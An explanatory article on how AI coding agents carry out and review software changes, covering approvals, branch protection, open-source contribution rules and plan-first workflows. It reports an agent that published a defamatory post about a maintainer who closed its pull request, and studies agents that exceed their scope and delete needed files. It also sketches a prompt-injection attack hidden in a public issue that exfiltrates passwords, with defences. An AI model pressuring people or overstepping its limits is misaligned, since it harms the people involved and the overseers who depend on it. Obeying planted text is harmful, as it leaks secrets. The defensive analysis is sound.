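# AI coding agents in multi-stage software development: prompts, pull requests, reviews and the handoffs between them

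## The stages of a software change and who now carries them out

A change to a program usually passes through several *stages* before anyone uses it. Somebody asks for it, somebody plans it and writes the code, automated tests run, a second person reviews the result, and the team merges the change into its shared code and deploys it. A *handoff* is the point where one worker passes the change to the next, and a *gate* is a condition the change must meet before entering the next stage.

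For decades people carried out nearly all of these stages, and scripts did the repetitive parts. AI systems now do much of the work. Anthropic's Claude models write about 80% of the code that enters the company's codebase, according to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer. Anthropic was merging over 30,000 changes a day by September 2026, up from about 2,500 in May (Anthropic, 2026). The stages themselves remain, and Clinton writes that a developer from a more traditional company would still recognise their names and purposes.

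### One field on a billing form

Suppose a company sells software to other businesses and bills them every month. Some customers will not pay an invoice unless it carries their own purchase-order number, so a support employee writes a request to add an optional purchase-order field to the billing form. On GitHub, where many teams keep their code, this request is called an *issue*, an entry in a list of work to do.

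The one-sentence request leaves many details open, such as how many characters a purchase-order number can have and whether it should also appear on credit notes. A plan settles these details and names the parts of the program that have to change, in this case the form, its database table and the template that prints the invoice.

A developer then writes the code. The team keeps it in a *repository*, which holds the files and their history, recorded as *commits*. A commit, known more generally as a *revision*, is a saved snapshot of the files, together with its author, its time and a pointer to the previous snapshot. Git, the most common version-control system, identifies each commit by a string computed from its contents, so changing a commit produces a different one. A *branch* is a name that points to the newest commit in a line of work and moves forward as developers add more. Most teams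 keep accepted code on a branch called main. The developer starts a separate branch for the purchase-order field so that her unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else, and after three commits the field works on her machine. She has also written two tests: one saves a number and checks that it appears on the invoice, and the other leaves the field blank and checks that the invoice still prints.

She then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge her branch into main. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a page with separate tabs for the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, and a comparison of the proposed files with the existing ones, which reviewers call the *diff*. While the work is unfinished, she can mark the pull request as a draft, which prevents anyone from merging it.

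The latest commit of the pull request is its *head revision*, the version that would enter main. Suppose a reviewer reads the three commits and notices that the form accepts text of any length while the invoice cuts it off after 20 characters. The developer adds a fourth commit that sets a limit. The fourth commit is now the head revision, so the review and test results for the third apply to a version that nobody will merge.

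That is why an *approval*, a review that the platform records as accepting a change, has to name one particular revision of it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), which presents a case study of a London financial-technology startup, notes that GitHub's record of an approval consists of an account, a revision, a state and a time. The record does not include how long the reviewer looked, or at what.

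A *required check* is an automated test run that must pass before the platform allows a merge. The code it tests may differ from the code that results from the merge. If a colleague renames the invoice template on main while the purchase-order change waits for review, both versions can pass their own tests but fail when combined. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a strict setting that prevents a pull request from merging until its branch contains the latest main. A loose setting requires fewer test runs, but the team discovers incompatible changes only after the merge.

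Approvals and checks block a merge only if an administrator requires them. *Branch protection* is the set of platform rules that enforce these requirements on a branch. For main, the company in the example might require one approval and a passing check, and have the platform dismiss an approval whenever later commits change the diff. GitHub exempts administrators from these rules by default, but a separate setting applies them to administrators too.

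Teams want a say over who approves changes to code such as billing. A *code owner* is a person or team that the repository lists as responsible for certain files. The list is a file in the repository, and a line in it might assign the billing folder to the finance engineers. GitHub then asks those engineers for a review whenever a pull request changes something in the folder. By default, it only requests the review. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, an administrator has to turn on the requirement for an owner's approval separately, and if several people own a file, approval from any one of them is enough.

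The pull request for the purchase-order field now has an approval and a passing check on its fourth commit, so it can be merged. Someone can do this by pressing a button, or GitHub can do it automatically once all the conditions hold. *Deployment*, which puts the merged code on the servers that customers use, may follow at once or wait for a release. Manji's company keeps a separate production branch, and every push to it deploys. The change is then in operation, and customers can expose gaps in the plan, for example by pasting in a number with a trailing space.

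### Agents at every stage

A *coding agent* is a language model that works in a loop with tools. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the surrounding software executes the model's actions and returns the results to the model until its task is considered complete. Older code-completion tools suggest a line or a block and leave the rest to the developer. An agent given the billing request would search the repository for the form, edit it, run the tests, get an error about a missing database column, add the column, run the tests again and open a pull request.

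A *session* is one continuous run of an agent, with its own instructions and transcript. Its length and scope depend on the product. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, sessions of GitHub's coding agent have a hard limit of 59 minutes, and each task covers one repository, one branch and one pull request. A person can start the agent by assigning an issue to it or mentioning it in a comment. A team can also have it start on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue. In that last case, the support employee who files the purchase-order request starts the agent, perhaps without knowing it.

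Bigger jobs involve many sessions. An *orchestrator* is an agent session that assigns work to other agents and collects their results, and a *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts for one limited job. Manji, the startup's technical lead, used both on a three-person engineering team. An orchestrator session kept the board of active work, wrote briefs for other sessions, integrated the results and ran the merges. Other sessions each handled a feature or a data task and started subagents for single steps. Another session reviewed pull requests in advance and relayed approvals. Every session began from a written brief and ended with a written handoff. In about a month, Manji's machine accumulated 2,172 session files with activity in them.

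An agent can now carry out any of the stages that the purchase-order field went through. GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent* explains that a person can ask Copilot to investigate the repository and draw up a plan before any code is written, and can steer the session with follow-up prompts while it runs. At Anthropic, Claude assesses the security risk of a proposed project from its design document. Clinton reports that if Claude rates the risk low enough, the team may approve its own project.

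More than one in five code reviews on GitHub involve an agent, according to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*. Some products, such as Devin and Cursor, write code, while others, such as CodeRabbit, comment on it, and several do both. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) uses the term "closed-loop AI review" for pull requests that have an AI agent as author and an AI agent as reviewer. The paper cautions that a person may also have reviewed the same pull request without appearing in the data.

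In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot could submit approvals that count toward the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators who turn it on can restrict it to certain files. The example company could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages and have people approve changes to the billing folder. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they do a person's.

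Agents also work on software that is already in use. When an alert fires at Anthropic, an agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause, drafts an incident report and sometimes writes code to fix the problem. Clinton explains that Anthropic deliberately does not let the agent deploy the fix, to limit the damage a single agent can do in production.

### Why the writer does not approve

Teams had reasons to separate writing from approving long before agents arrived, the most familiar being to catch errors. A second reader brings knowledge that the writer lacked, and much of it isn't recorded in the repository, such as past incidents, odd customers, and limits on how the system runs. The finance engineer who reviews the purchase-order field may remember that a tax export reads the same database table and breaks when someone adds a column. GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' work emphasizes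 this kind of context because an agent has none of it unless somebody wrote it down. There is some evidence that review helps. Manji cites work by McIntosh and colleagues (2014) on three open-source projects, which associated review coverage and participation with software quality. This association doesn't show how much of the quality came from the reviewing, since careful teams may also review more.

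Review also spreads knowledge. Manji cites Bacchelli and Bird (2013) for the point that review serves understanding as well as finding defects, and that counting approvals doesn't measure this. After an ordinary review, two people know how the purchase-order field works, so one can cover for the other. If an agent wrote the field, the reviewer may be the only person who has ever read the code, and if the reviewer approves it without reading it, nobody at the company understands how the field works. The agent's own account of its work can also be short-lived, since Claude Code, the agent that Manji's team used, deletes its session transcripts after about 30 days.

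The remaining reason is that a recorded approval from someone other than the author is convenient evidence for customers, auditors and security teams, who want to know that no one person could slip a change into the product. Manji's startup was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a business protects its clients' data. The relevant criterion is that a company authorises, tests, approves and implements its changes in a controlled way. The startup chose approval by a non-author as its evidence, although the criterion does not require a second person.

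SLSA, a public framework for securing software on its way from developers to users, has a stricter version. At the highest level in its *Source*, two "trusted persons", either the author and a reviewer or two reviewers, must agree to every change on a protected branch. They must agree to the final revision, so the fourth commit on the purchase-order branch would need its own review. The stated benefits are that malicious changes are harder to introduce and that the code is more likely to reflect what the organisation intended.

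All of this requires two people, but platforms count accounts. Early SLSA drafts explicitly linked the two. One defined strong authentication as authentication that "maps back to a specific person". Another said an attacker would have to compromise the accounts of two members of the organisation. The later text defines a trusted person as a human being and puts automation in a separate role, the "trusted robot", to which an organisation may grant standing exceptions.

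When only people could review code, a team could reasonably treat an account's approval as its owner's. Now an agent can work through a developer's login, and an approval it submits there looks the same on the record as one from the developer. If the agent has its own account, the team has to decide how much weight to give its approvals. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks Copilot for a pull request cannot give one of the required approvals, so another reviewer has to. The rule in effect treats the requester as a co-author. Yet an administrator can let Copilot itself serve as the reviewer on other changes. GitHub (2026) has also extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent. Because these reviews are not tied to a licensed person's account, GitHub bills the organisation for them.

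### Five handoffs

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) distinguish who starts the work from who authorises its completion. A single author and a single reviewer used to settle both questions between them. The paper also distinguishes *endorsement*, the clear acceptance of a particular change, from *accountability*, the responsibility for code once it is in the codebase. Accountability can exist without endorsement. If the purchase-order field change merges automatically after a check passes and then causes the wrong number to print on 400 invoices, the company is accountable to its customers even if nobody there accepted the change. Who inside the company should have caught the mistake depends on what happened at the handoffs.

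| Handoff | What passes across | In the billing example | Question of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to agent | A request, its limits, and access to the repository | "Add an optional purchase-order field" | Who settles what the request leaves open, such as the maximum length? |
| Agent to agent | A brief or plan, unfinished code, test results, a summary of the work so far | An orchestrator gives the invoice template to a subagent | Who answers for an instruction that drops out, or a summary that is wrong? |
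| Agent to reviewer | A pull request: description, diff and check results at a given head revision | Four commits and two tests | Who has read the code, and who can explain it? |
| Reviewer to merge | An approval that names a revision, and the required check on that revision | A finance engineer's approval of the fourth commit | Who decided to accept this version, and is that the person whose account appears? |
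| Merge to operation | The merged revision, and the means to deploy, watch and undo it | The new field goes live on the customers' billing page | Who watches it in use, who may reverse it, and who answers to the customer? |

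## Dividing the stages between people, the team's agents and external agents

A team that uses agents in its pipeline has to decide who hands over the work and who receives it at each handoff. It first decides who starts a change, then who carries it forward, who has the authority to accept it, and whether they accept it before or after the merge.

### Starting a change and carrying it forward

When an issue is assigned to an agent, a person has decided to start the work, but an agent that runs on a schedule can start without that decision. The publisher O'Reilly describes an Anthropic employee who scheduled Claude Code to scan a feedback channel for messages that nobody had answered in 24 hours and open a pull request for each. When a colleague sat down to fix one of these problems, her own Claude session found that the change had already landed.

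This saves everyone time on a small bug, but it also means that nobody decided whether the feedback deserved a change. That decision matters for the purchase-order field because the field affects invoices and a tax export, and a schedule can't account for those effects.

After a pull request opens, much minor work remains, such as fixing a failed check, addressing review comments or resolving a conflict caused by a merge to main. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that an agent commonly does this work on the Claude Code team, so an author who steps away may return to a pull request that an agent has already revised. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes a narrower arrangement, in which the author or a reviewer tags Claude on a particular comment and Claude pushes a fix. Both the request and the change stay in the discussion thread.

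The narrower arrangement requires a person's decision before each new commit. The broader one interrupts people less, but the head revision can change while the author is away, and the author then has to read the new version before vouching for it. In both, someone else decides whether to accept the change. In Anthropic's recommended setup, Claude's findings don't approve or block a change on their own, and a code owner still has to approve it.

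### Who started and who merged 29,585 pull requests

Chung and Hassan measured how far teams had separated starting a change from accepting it. They began with 33,600 pull requests from public repositories that had more than 100 GitHub stars and used at least one of five tools: Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code and OpenAI's agents. They then removed those with no commit or no recorded ending, which left 29,585.

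Each pull request gets two labels from its event log. The *initiator* is the account that made the first commit, and the *approver* is the account that merged the pull request. An account counts as an agent if GitHub marks it as a bot or its name contains a string such as "copilot" or "devin". Every other account counts as a person. Two kinds of initiator and three possible endings give six scenarios.

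| First commit | A person's account merged it | A bot account merged it | Closed without a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| By an agent | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 (14 pull requests) | Scenario 3 |
| By a person | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 (40 pull requests) | Scenario 6 |

The tools fell into two groups. An agent's account made the first commit in at least 96% of pull requests with Copilot, Cursor and Devin, which the paper calls *collaborators*. A person's account did so in at least 95.6% with Claude Code and OpenAI's agents, which the paper calls *assistants*. The choice of tool strongly predicted the scenario. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.50, and the paper's threshold for a large effect in a table of this size is 0.25.

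The "initiator" here is the account that made the first commit, which may not belong to whoever started the work. If a developer assigns an issue to Copilot, the pull request counts as agent-initiated because Copilot makes the first commit. A pull request counts as human-initiated if the agent commits under its user's login. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from which account each tool commits with rather than from who started the work.

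The groups also differed in how often their pull requests entered a recorded review. Copilot's did 90.3% of the time, and Devin's and Cursor's about half the time. Of the pull requests made with OpenAI's agents, 76.5% went straight from the initial work to an end state with no recorded review. The share was 37.6% for Claude Code, close to Cursor's 34.6%, though the sample included only 338 Claude Code pull requests.

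A repository's rules and habits seem to explain a good part of whether anyone reviews a change. In one of the paper's checks, which covered 34 repositories that used both kinds of tool, the difference in who made the first commit was still as large, at 96.8 percentage points, but the difference in review partly reversed. This is evidence against the idea that people look harder at work an agent started.

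The tools hardly differed on merging. Bot accounts performed 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total. In 33 of those, a person had finished a review first and the bot only carried out the merge. The other 21 have no recorded review. GitHub records which account executed a merge but not who decided on it, so the log looks the same whether somebody switched on automatic merging, somebody waived a rule once, or an agent decided by itself. Chung and Hassan therefore treat the 21 as an upper bound on merges that agents decided. This bound covers only bot accounts, since an agent merging through a developer's login would count as a person.

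So people kept almost all the authority to merge, at least formally. The log doesn't record how much judgment they exercised. The sample also under-represents long discussions, because 42.4% of Copilot's pull requests were excluded, most of them because the data collection had cut off long timelines. And about 92% of the pull requests date from April to September 2025, a year before GitHub let Copilot's approvals count toward the required number. The study is good evidence of how teams divided merge authority between people and agents in 2025, but some companies have changed that division since.

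### Moving checks to after the merge

One of them is Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* explains why the company changed its rules for that monorepo, a repository that holds the code of many projects. Pull requests there had taken 29 hours on average to go from ready for review to merged. People had approved more than half of them without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. This doesn't prove that nobody was reading, since a good change may need no comment, but a day is a long time to wait for a review that usually changed nothing.

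Anthropic faced the same problem at a larger scale. Its May figure of 2,500 merges a day was an average, but its September figure of over 30,000 looks like a peak. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's chart shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and 30,401 on the busiest day, September 9. Even the lower rate is far more than people could read. Five minutes on each of 17,000 changes would take about 1,400 hours a day, the full working day of about 177 people.

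The automated checks were also under strain. Anthropic's test systems fetch a copy of the code about 25 million times a day, and a compressed working copy is over 25 gigabytes. The company estimates that naive fetching with Git would have generated more than 600 petabytes of traffic a day. Seven people built a replacement called Scion, and Anthropic finished moving to it within five months. Between late May and mid-July, a new review system called Antique replaced pull requests, and changes to Anthropic's main repository now arrive as Antique "change requests".

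*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes in detail where checks now happen in the team's process. The team, which keeps its own repository outside the monorepo, wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, and with no rise in incidents or *reverts* (merges that the team later undoes).

Much of the checking has moved earlier. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent that hasn't seen Claude's session reads the diff. Clinton describes a similar shift in security, where the agent gets written guidelines as it writes code, and the guidelines are updated when a new kind of bug is discovered. When the pull request opens, required checks and automated reviews run, and an unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier then estimates the risk, which determines whether two people,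 one or none must approve the change. Changes to certain parts of the code always need a person's approval. At the merge, a queue repeats the checks on the latest main with the change applied, which catches the renamed-template problem from the billing example.

The main test that has moved to after the merge is whether the change works for the people who use it. New code sits behind a *feature flag*, a switch that turns a piece of the program on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use the code first. It then goes to users on a channel for the latest version, and later to those on a slower, stable channel. The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble and can turn off the flag or revert the change. Under this arrangement, the purchase-order field would enter main within hours, but customers would see it only after colleagues had printed some invoices with it.

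People focus their review on the changes that could do the most damage. In his notes on a conversation about Claude Code, Willison reports that critical changes still get a manual review, while the outer layers of the product rely increasingly on automated reviewers.

The results look good so far. Wang reports that from June to September merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before. Mistakes that someone repairs with a further change may also never count as reverts. Anthropic released several stronger models over those months, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new process and how much from the models writing better code. The figures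 do rule out the collapse in quality that a believer in line-by-line review might have predicted.

The risks show up slowly in revert rates. One is that people stop understanding the program. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody holds a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase, and one pull request there went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Another risk is that the automated reviewers share the writer's blind spots, since all of them are Claude. The developer paddo checked this on other projects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026). In 51 cases, a second model, sometimes from another company, reviewed a change that Claude had passed, and in 29 of them it found a serious bug. One person's logs can't establish a rate for Anthropic, but these results are a reason to try a different model as reviewer.

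A third risk is that some changes can't be undone. Turning off a flag removes a broken field from a form, but it doesn't recall 400 wrong invoices, restore a deleted table or make a leaked password secret again. Anthropic's arrangement is faster than checking everything before the merge, but it prevents fewer faults and relies on recovering from the rest. That is reasonable where recovery takes minutes and few people see the fault. A company that ships software twice a year to run on its customers' own servers can't recover that way, so it should keep requiring checks before the merge.

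### Two kinds of external agent

Everything so far concerns agents the team runs itself. An *external agent* is one somebody else runs or supplies. The term covers two very different situations.

The first kind of external agent is a product, such as another company's coding or review agent, that the team installs and connects to its repository. It is like a contractor in most respects, because the team chooses what it may read and change, knows which company to contact when it goes wrong, and can withdraw its access.

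The second is a stranger's agent that sends a pull request to a public project. It works in a *fork*, a separate copy of the repository, and has no permission to change the original, so it can only propose changes. The maintainers, who look after the project, have no contract with the agent's owner and may not know who that is.

An agent that the team installs has real permissions from its first day, while an outside contributor's agent can damage the code only if someone merges its work. The outside agent still takes up attention, and many open-source projects have little to spare.

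### What open-source projects ask of strangers

Until recently, a pull request took its author some effort, which kept the numbers down. Neil (2026), a maintainer, reports in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* receiving far more pull requests relative to bug reports than a year earlier. Neil suspects that many come from people who don't use the software but ask Claude for interesting projects, then for problems in them, then for fixes, because contributions look good to recruiters. Projects have responded with four kinds of rules.

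The simplest policy is to ban AI-written code. A project might do this for legal reasons, if it doubts that contributors can certify their right to submit a model's output. A ban is easy to state and spares maintainers from arguing over individual cases, but it is nearly unenforceable against contributors who don't disclose that they used AI, so it mainly turns away honest people. It can also keep out a lot of useful work. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026), who maintains this library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of its pull requests involve AI in some way. The AI-written fixes that de Icaza had found earlier in forks of the project patched symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year such fixes have mostly been close to right, and users who would once have sent only a complaint now send a fix.

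A disclosure rule is less demanding, since contributors only have to state whether they used AI. The maintainer can then decide how closely to read each pull request, and an honest contributor loses little. But the same label applies to someone who spent a day testing an agent's patch and someone who never opened it. If four-fifths of pull requests carry the label, as they might at SwiftTerm, it hardly helps the maintainer sort them.

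A third rule requires a person who can answer for the change. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month, requires a human in the loop for new code who can show that they understand it. The rule allows any tool, as long as the reviewer has somebody to talk to. Applying it takes time, though, because maintainers have to question contributors to find out whether they understand a change. De Icaza describes contributors who paste each review comment into a chatbot and paste the answer back, so the maintainer is in effect talking to the model. In *When the Human Disappears*, Wasser (2026) reports that fifteen maintainers who met at the EuroPython conference kept returning to this loss of human contact. Review is one of the ways a project finds its future maintainers, and a contributor who only relays a chatbot's answers is unlikely to become one.

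Matplotlib's rule led to a dispute in February 2026. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun opened a pull request with a performance improvement, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, routinely closed it. The agent then researched Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". A second post advised others to fight back. Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), quotes both posts at length and says the first presented invented details as fact.

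Both sides agree that Shambaugh closed the pull request because of who had sent it. The agent's post argued that a project should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. This is partly right, since a faster chart library is faster for everyone. But a volunteer has to spend time reviewing a patch to establish its merits, while the patch may have taken its sender almost no effort. After the merge, the maintainers also have to keep the code working, and they may need to ask its author why it does what it does.

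In this episode, the maintainers could close a pull request but had nobody to complain to until the agent's operator came forward. When Shambaugh wrote his account, he did not know who owned the agent, and thought it more than likely that nobody had told it to attack him. No company could switch it off, because people run agents of this type, built with free software called OpenClaw, on their own computers. A follow-up post on the same blog is titled "The Operator Came Forward".

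The fourth kind of rule limits who may open a pull request. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that two open-source projects, Flue and tldraw, refuse pull requests from outsiders and have the maintainers' own agents write the code. When an agent can write a patch in minutes, the valuable part of an outside contribution is often the report of what went wrong, and a project can accept reports without accepting code. However, newcomers lose the usual way of proving themselves. A milder rule caps how many pull requests a new account may have open at once, which stops mass submissions but still lets newcomers make a first attempt.

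Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June 2026. MacManus describes the kind of "software factory" that projects like this now use, in which agents sort contributions, reproduce reported bugs, and write and review fixes, and a person merges them. This reduces the maintainers' work, but it also exposes the project's own agents to text from strangers.

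### Outside text and write permissions

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't reliably tell the two apart. Anyone who can get text in front of an agent can therefore try to give it orders, which is known as *prompt injection*. Clinton counts agents hijacked this way among the threats Anthropic plans for, and the company's response includes limits on agents' access and identity.

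Suppose the billing company's repository is public and an agent starts whenever anyone opens an issue. A stranger files a plausible request about purchase-order numbers. In text that the web page doesn't display, the stranger also tells the agent to add a line to the deployment script that sends the company's passwords to an outside address. The stranger doesn't have permission to change the script, but can in effect use the agent's permission if the agent follows the hidden text.

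Telling the agent to ignore orders hidden in an issue helps somewhat, but the attacker can keep rewording the issue until one version works. It is safer to limit what a successful attack can do. The agent that reads issues from the public should have no write access and no passwords. Its output should be tightly restricted, for example to a choice from a fixed list of labels, because a free-text summary can carry the attacker's instructions to the next agent. A second agent, with permission to write to a branch, should start only after a team member has read the request and restated it.

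The same caution applies wherever outsiders' text can end up, including code comments, error logs, web pages and third-party documentation. It also applies to a feedback channel if customers can post in it and a scheduled agent turns the posts into pull requests. A team that lets people summon an agent by tagging it in a comment should check that strangers can't summon it. On a stranger's pull request, an automated reviewer's approval shouldn't count toward the merge, since the stranger wrote everything the reviewer is reading. The automated tests on that pull request run the stranger's code, so they need an environment without secrets.

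The arrangements below can coexist in one repository, with the billing folder under the first and the help pages under the third.

| Arrangement | Who starts and who accepts | Where the gate stands | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent assists a person | A person starts and directs the work; another person accepts it | Before the merge | Mistakes are hard to undo, or the team needs to know the code well |
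| Agent carries the pull request | A person assigns the task; a person accepts the result | Before the merge | Reviewers can keep up with the number of changes |
| Approval according to risk | A person, a schedule or an event starts the work; two people, one or none accept it | Automated checks before the merge, gradual release after it | Changes are numerous, rollback takes minutes and someone is watching |
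| Installed third-party agent | A team member starts it; a person accepts the result | Before the merge, with access limited to what the task needs | The team can restrict the agent's permissions and withdraw them |
| Outside pull requests with a named person | An outsider starts; a maintainer accepts after the outsider explains the change | Before the merge | The project wants new contributors and has time to talk to them |
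| Outside reports only | An outsider reports a problem; a maintainer passes it to the project's agents and accepts the fix | Before an agent with write access starts, and again before the merge | Reports are many, maintainers are few and they have capable agents of their own |

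## Turning a request into an approved plan before code is written

An agent that receives the one-sentence request for a purchase-order field can start coding immediately and guess at whatever the request leaves open. The reviewer then has to find those guesses scattered through the diff. Many teams have the agent write a plan first, so that a person can correct the guesses before they are built into the code.

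### From a prompt to a task list

Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex each have a *plan mode*, in which the agent reads the repository without editing it and drafts a plan. The developer can ask for changes to the plan, and the agent starts work once the developer accepts it.

*Spec-driven development* spreads the same thinking over several documents that the team keeps alongside the code. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes the sequence in Spec Kit, the company's open-source toolkit. The developer writes a short prompt about what the change should do and why, and the agent expands it into a specification, or *spec*. The developer then gives technical direction, and the agent writes a plan and breaks it into a list of tasks. According to Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit*, further commands have the agent ask the developer about gaps in the spec and check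 that the three documents agree. Piskala (2026) explains in *Spec-Driven Development* that a person reviews and refines each document before the agent moves on to the next.

| Document | What it settles | What the person approves | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the change should do and what it should leave alone | This is the change we want | An optional field of up to 20 characters, printed on invoices but not on credit notes |
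| Plan | The files, the design decisions and the assumptions behind them | This approach fits the system we have | One new column in the billing table, which the tax export must tolerate |
| Task list | Separate pieces of work, each with its files and its check | Each task is small enough to check and leaves no decision open | First the column, then the form, then the invoice template |

A correction takes more work with each row. Adding credit notes takes one sentence in the spec, but once the tasks have run it takes another round of coding, testing and review. The documents also need different readers, because the support employee who filed the request can judge the spec, but only someone who knows the billing system can judge the plan.

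Software engineers have recommended writing a specification first for about five decades, but specs took a long time to write and went out of date as the program changed. An agent can now draft one in minutes, which saves much of the writing time but doesn't keep the spec current. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active repositories, where 81.5% of spec files had a single recorded commit. Certain tools write a new file for every change, which accounts for some of these files, but the figure doesn't suggest that many teams keep their specs up to date.

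The practitioners mostly wrote specs for new features and skipped them for small fixes, one-off scripts and urgent repairs. Most found that agents worked more reliably from a spec, though they couldn't tell how much of this was due to the specs and how much to the models improving over the same months. After months of using the method, one team wrote on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code".

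*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues on 16,991 agent runs, in which suitable plans helped agents resolve issues but poor plans were worse than no plan. The agents also frequently departed from their plans. So a plan is worth the trouble for the purchase-order field, which touches invoices, a database table and an export, but probably not for a misspelled label on the same form.

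### What a task should state

The vendors give similar advice. OpenAI recommends stating the goal, the relevant context, the constraints and what must be true when the work is done. GitHub asks for a description of the problem, complete acceptance criteria and directions about which files to change. GitHub's *Using the Copilot Coding Agent* adds that a task should state what the agent must not do, such as "don't modify the database schema". *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a workflow in which the agent carrying out a task must also stop whenever it is in doubt.

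Besides its goal, a task should state which files may change, what is out of scope, which check will decide whether the work is finished, and when the agent should stop and ask. The file list lets anyone compare what the agent changed with what it was allowed to change. The out-of-scope list matters most for changes that might seem helpful, such as tidying nearby code. The check should be a command with an expected result, such as a passing test, because people can disagree about whether a form "works properly".

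The original request was "Add an optional purchase-order field to the billing form." As a task, it might read:

> Goal: Print a customer's purchase-order number on their invoices. The field is optional and accepts up to 20 characters. Remove spaces at either end before saving.
>
> Files you may change: the billing form, the invoice template, the billing tests, and one new migration that adds one column to the billing table.
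>
> Out of scope: credit notes, the tax export, invoices we have already sent, and any tidying of nearby code.
>
> Check: Add tests for a blank field, a 20-character number, a 21-character number and a number with a trailing space. Run all the billing tests and the tax-export test, and make sure they all pass.
>
> Stop and ask if the tax-export test fails, if the work needs a file that isn't on the list, or if anything here is ambiguous. Report other problems you notice, but don't fix them.

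A *migration* is a script that changes the structure of a database. The task permits one specific schema change because the number has to be stored somewhere. The lines about the tax export record what the finance engineer knows about it. If the export has no test, the plan needs an earlier task to write one.

There is little evidence on how much a complete task of this kind improves the result. Calboreanu (2026), in *Context Engineering*, reports that one operator accepted the first result for 55% of 200 carefully assembled requests, against 32% of 50 ordinary ones. The study did not randomly assign requests to the two groups, so the kind of work or the operator's growing experience could explain some of the gap. There is better evidence on stating the scope.

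### What a scope statement changes

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents do more than an ordinary request calls for. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the production credentials. A test that checks only whether the junk is gone would pass an agent that deleted all five files, including the credentials. The study decides whether an agent went too far by applying fixed rules to a record of its actions and the files it left behind.

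In a pilot, the researchers ran 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt included a block stating what the user had authorised. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 acted outside the request in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% (13 of 76) without it. Removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

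Qu and colleagues present this as a problem for benchmarks. If the prompt states the boundary, the test measures whether the agent can match its actions to a text, not whether it can work out the boundary itself. This is encouraging for someone writing a task, because they want the agent to match its actions to the text.

The effect is probably much smaller in everyday use, though. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the result as an upper limit. They also built 500 scenarios that varied the wording, folder, distractions and available mistakes along with the scope statement. In these, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs without a scope statement and 11.8% with an explicit one, a 2.6-point gap that could easily be due to chance. In one scenario with explicit limits, GLM-4.6 running in another agent, OpenHands, deleted a file marked "do not delete" and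 a database script the company needed for compliance.

The choice of agent made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which the paper classes as an agent that asks before it continues. The researchers had turned off confirmation prompts in every product, so a developer who leaves them on should see less overstepping. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, found overstepping in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. It looked for scenarios that bring the behaviour out, so this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary work.

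A scope statement takes a few lines and may prevent some serious damage, so it belongs in every task. But it can't replace checking which files changed.

### Whether anyone reads the plan

A scope statement also gives the reviewer something definite to approve, but only if they read it. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent reading them, or just approving them. One said that repeated confirmation requests had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan but then inspected the resulting code line by line. Agarwal and colleagues found that most people who used spec tools either read specs partially or had other agents review them. Those who read every spec in full typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers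 reviewed specs together.

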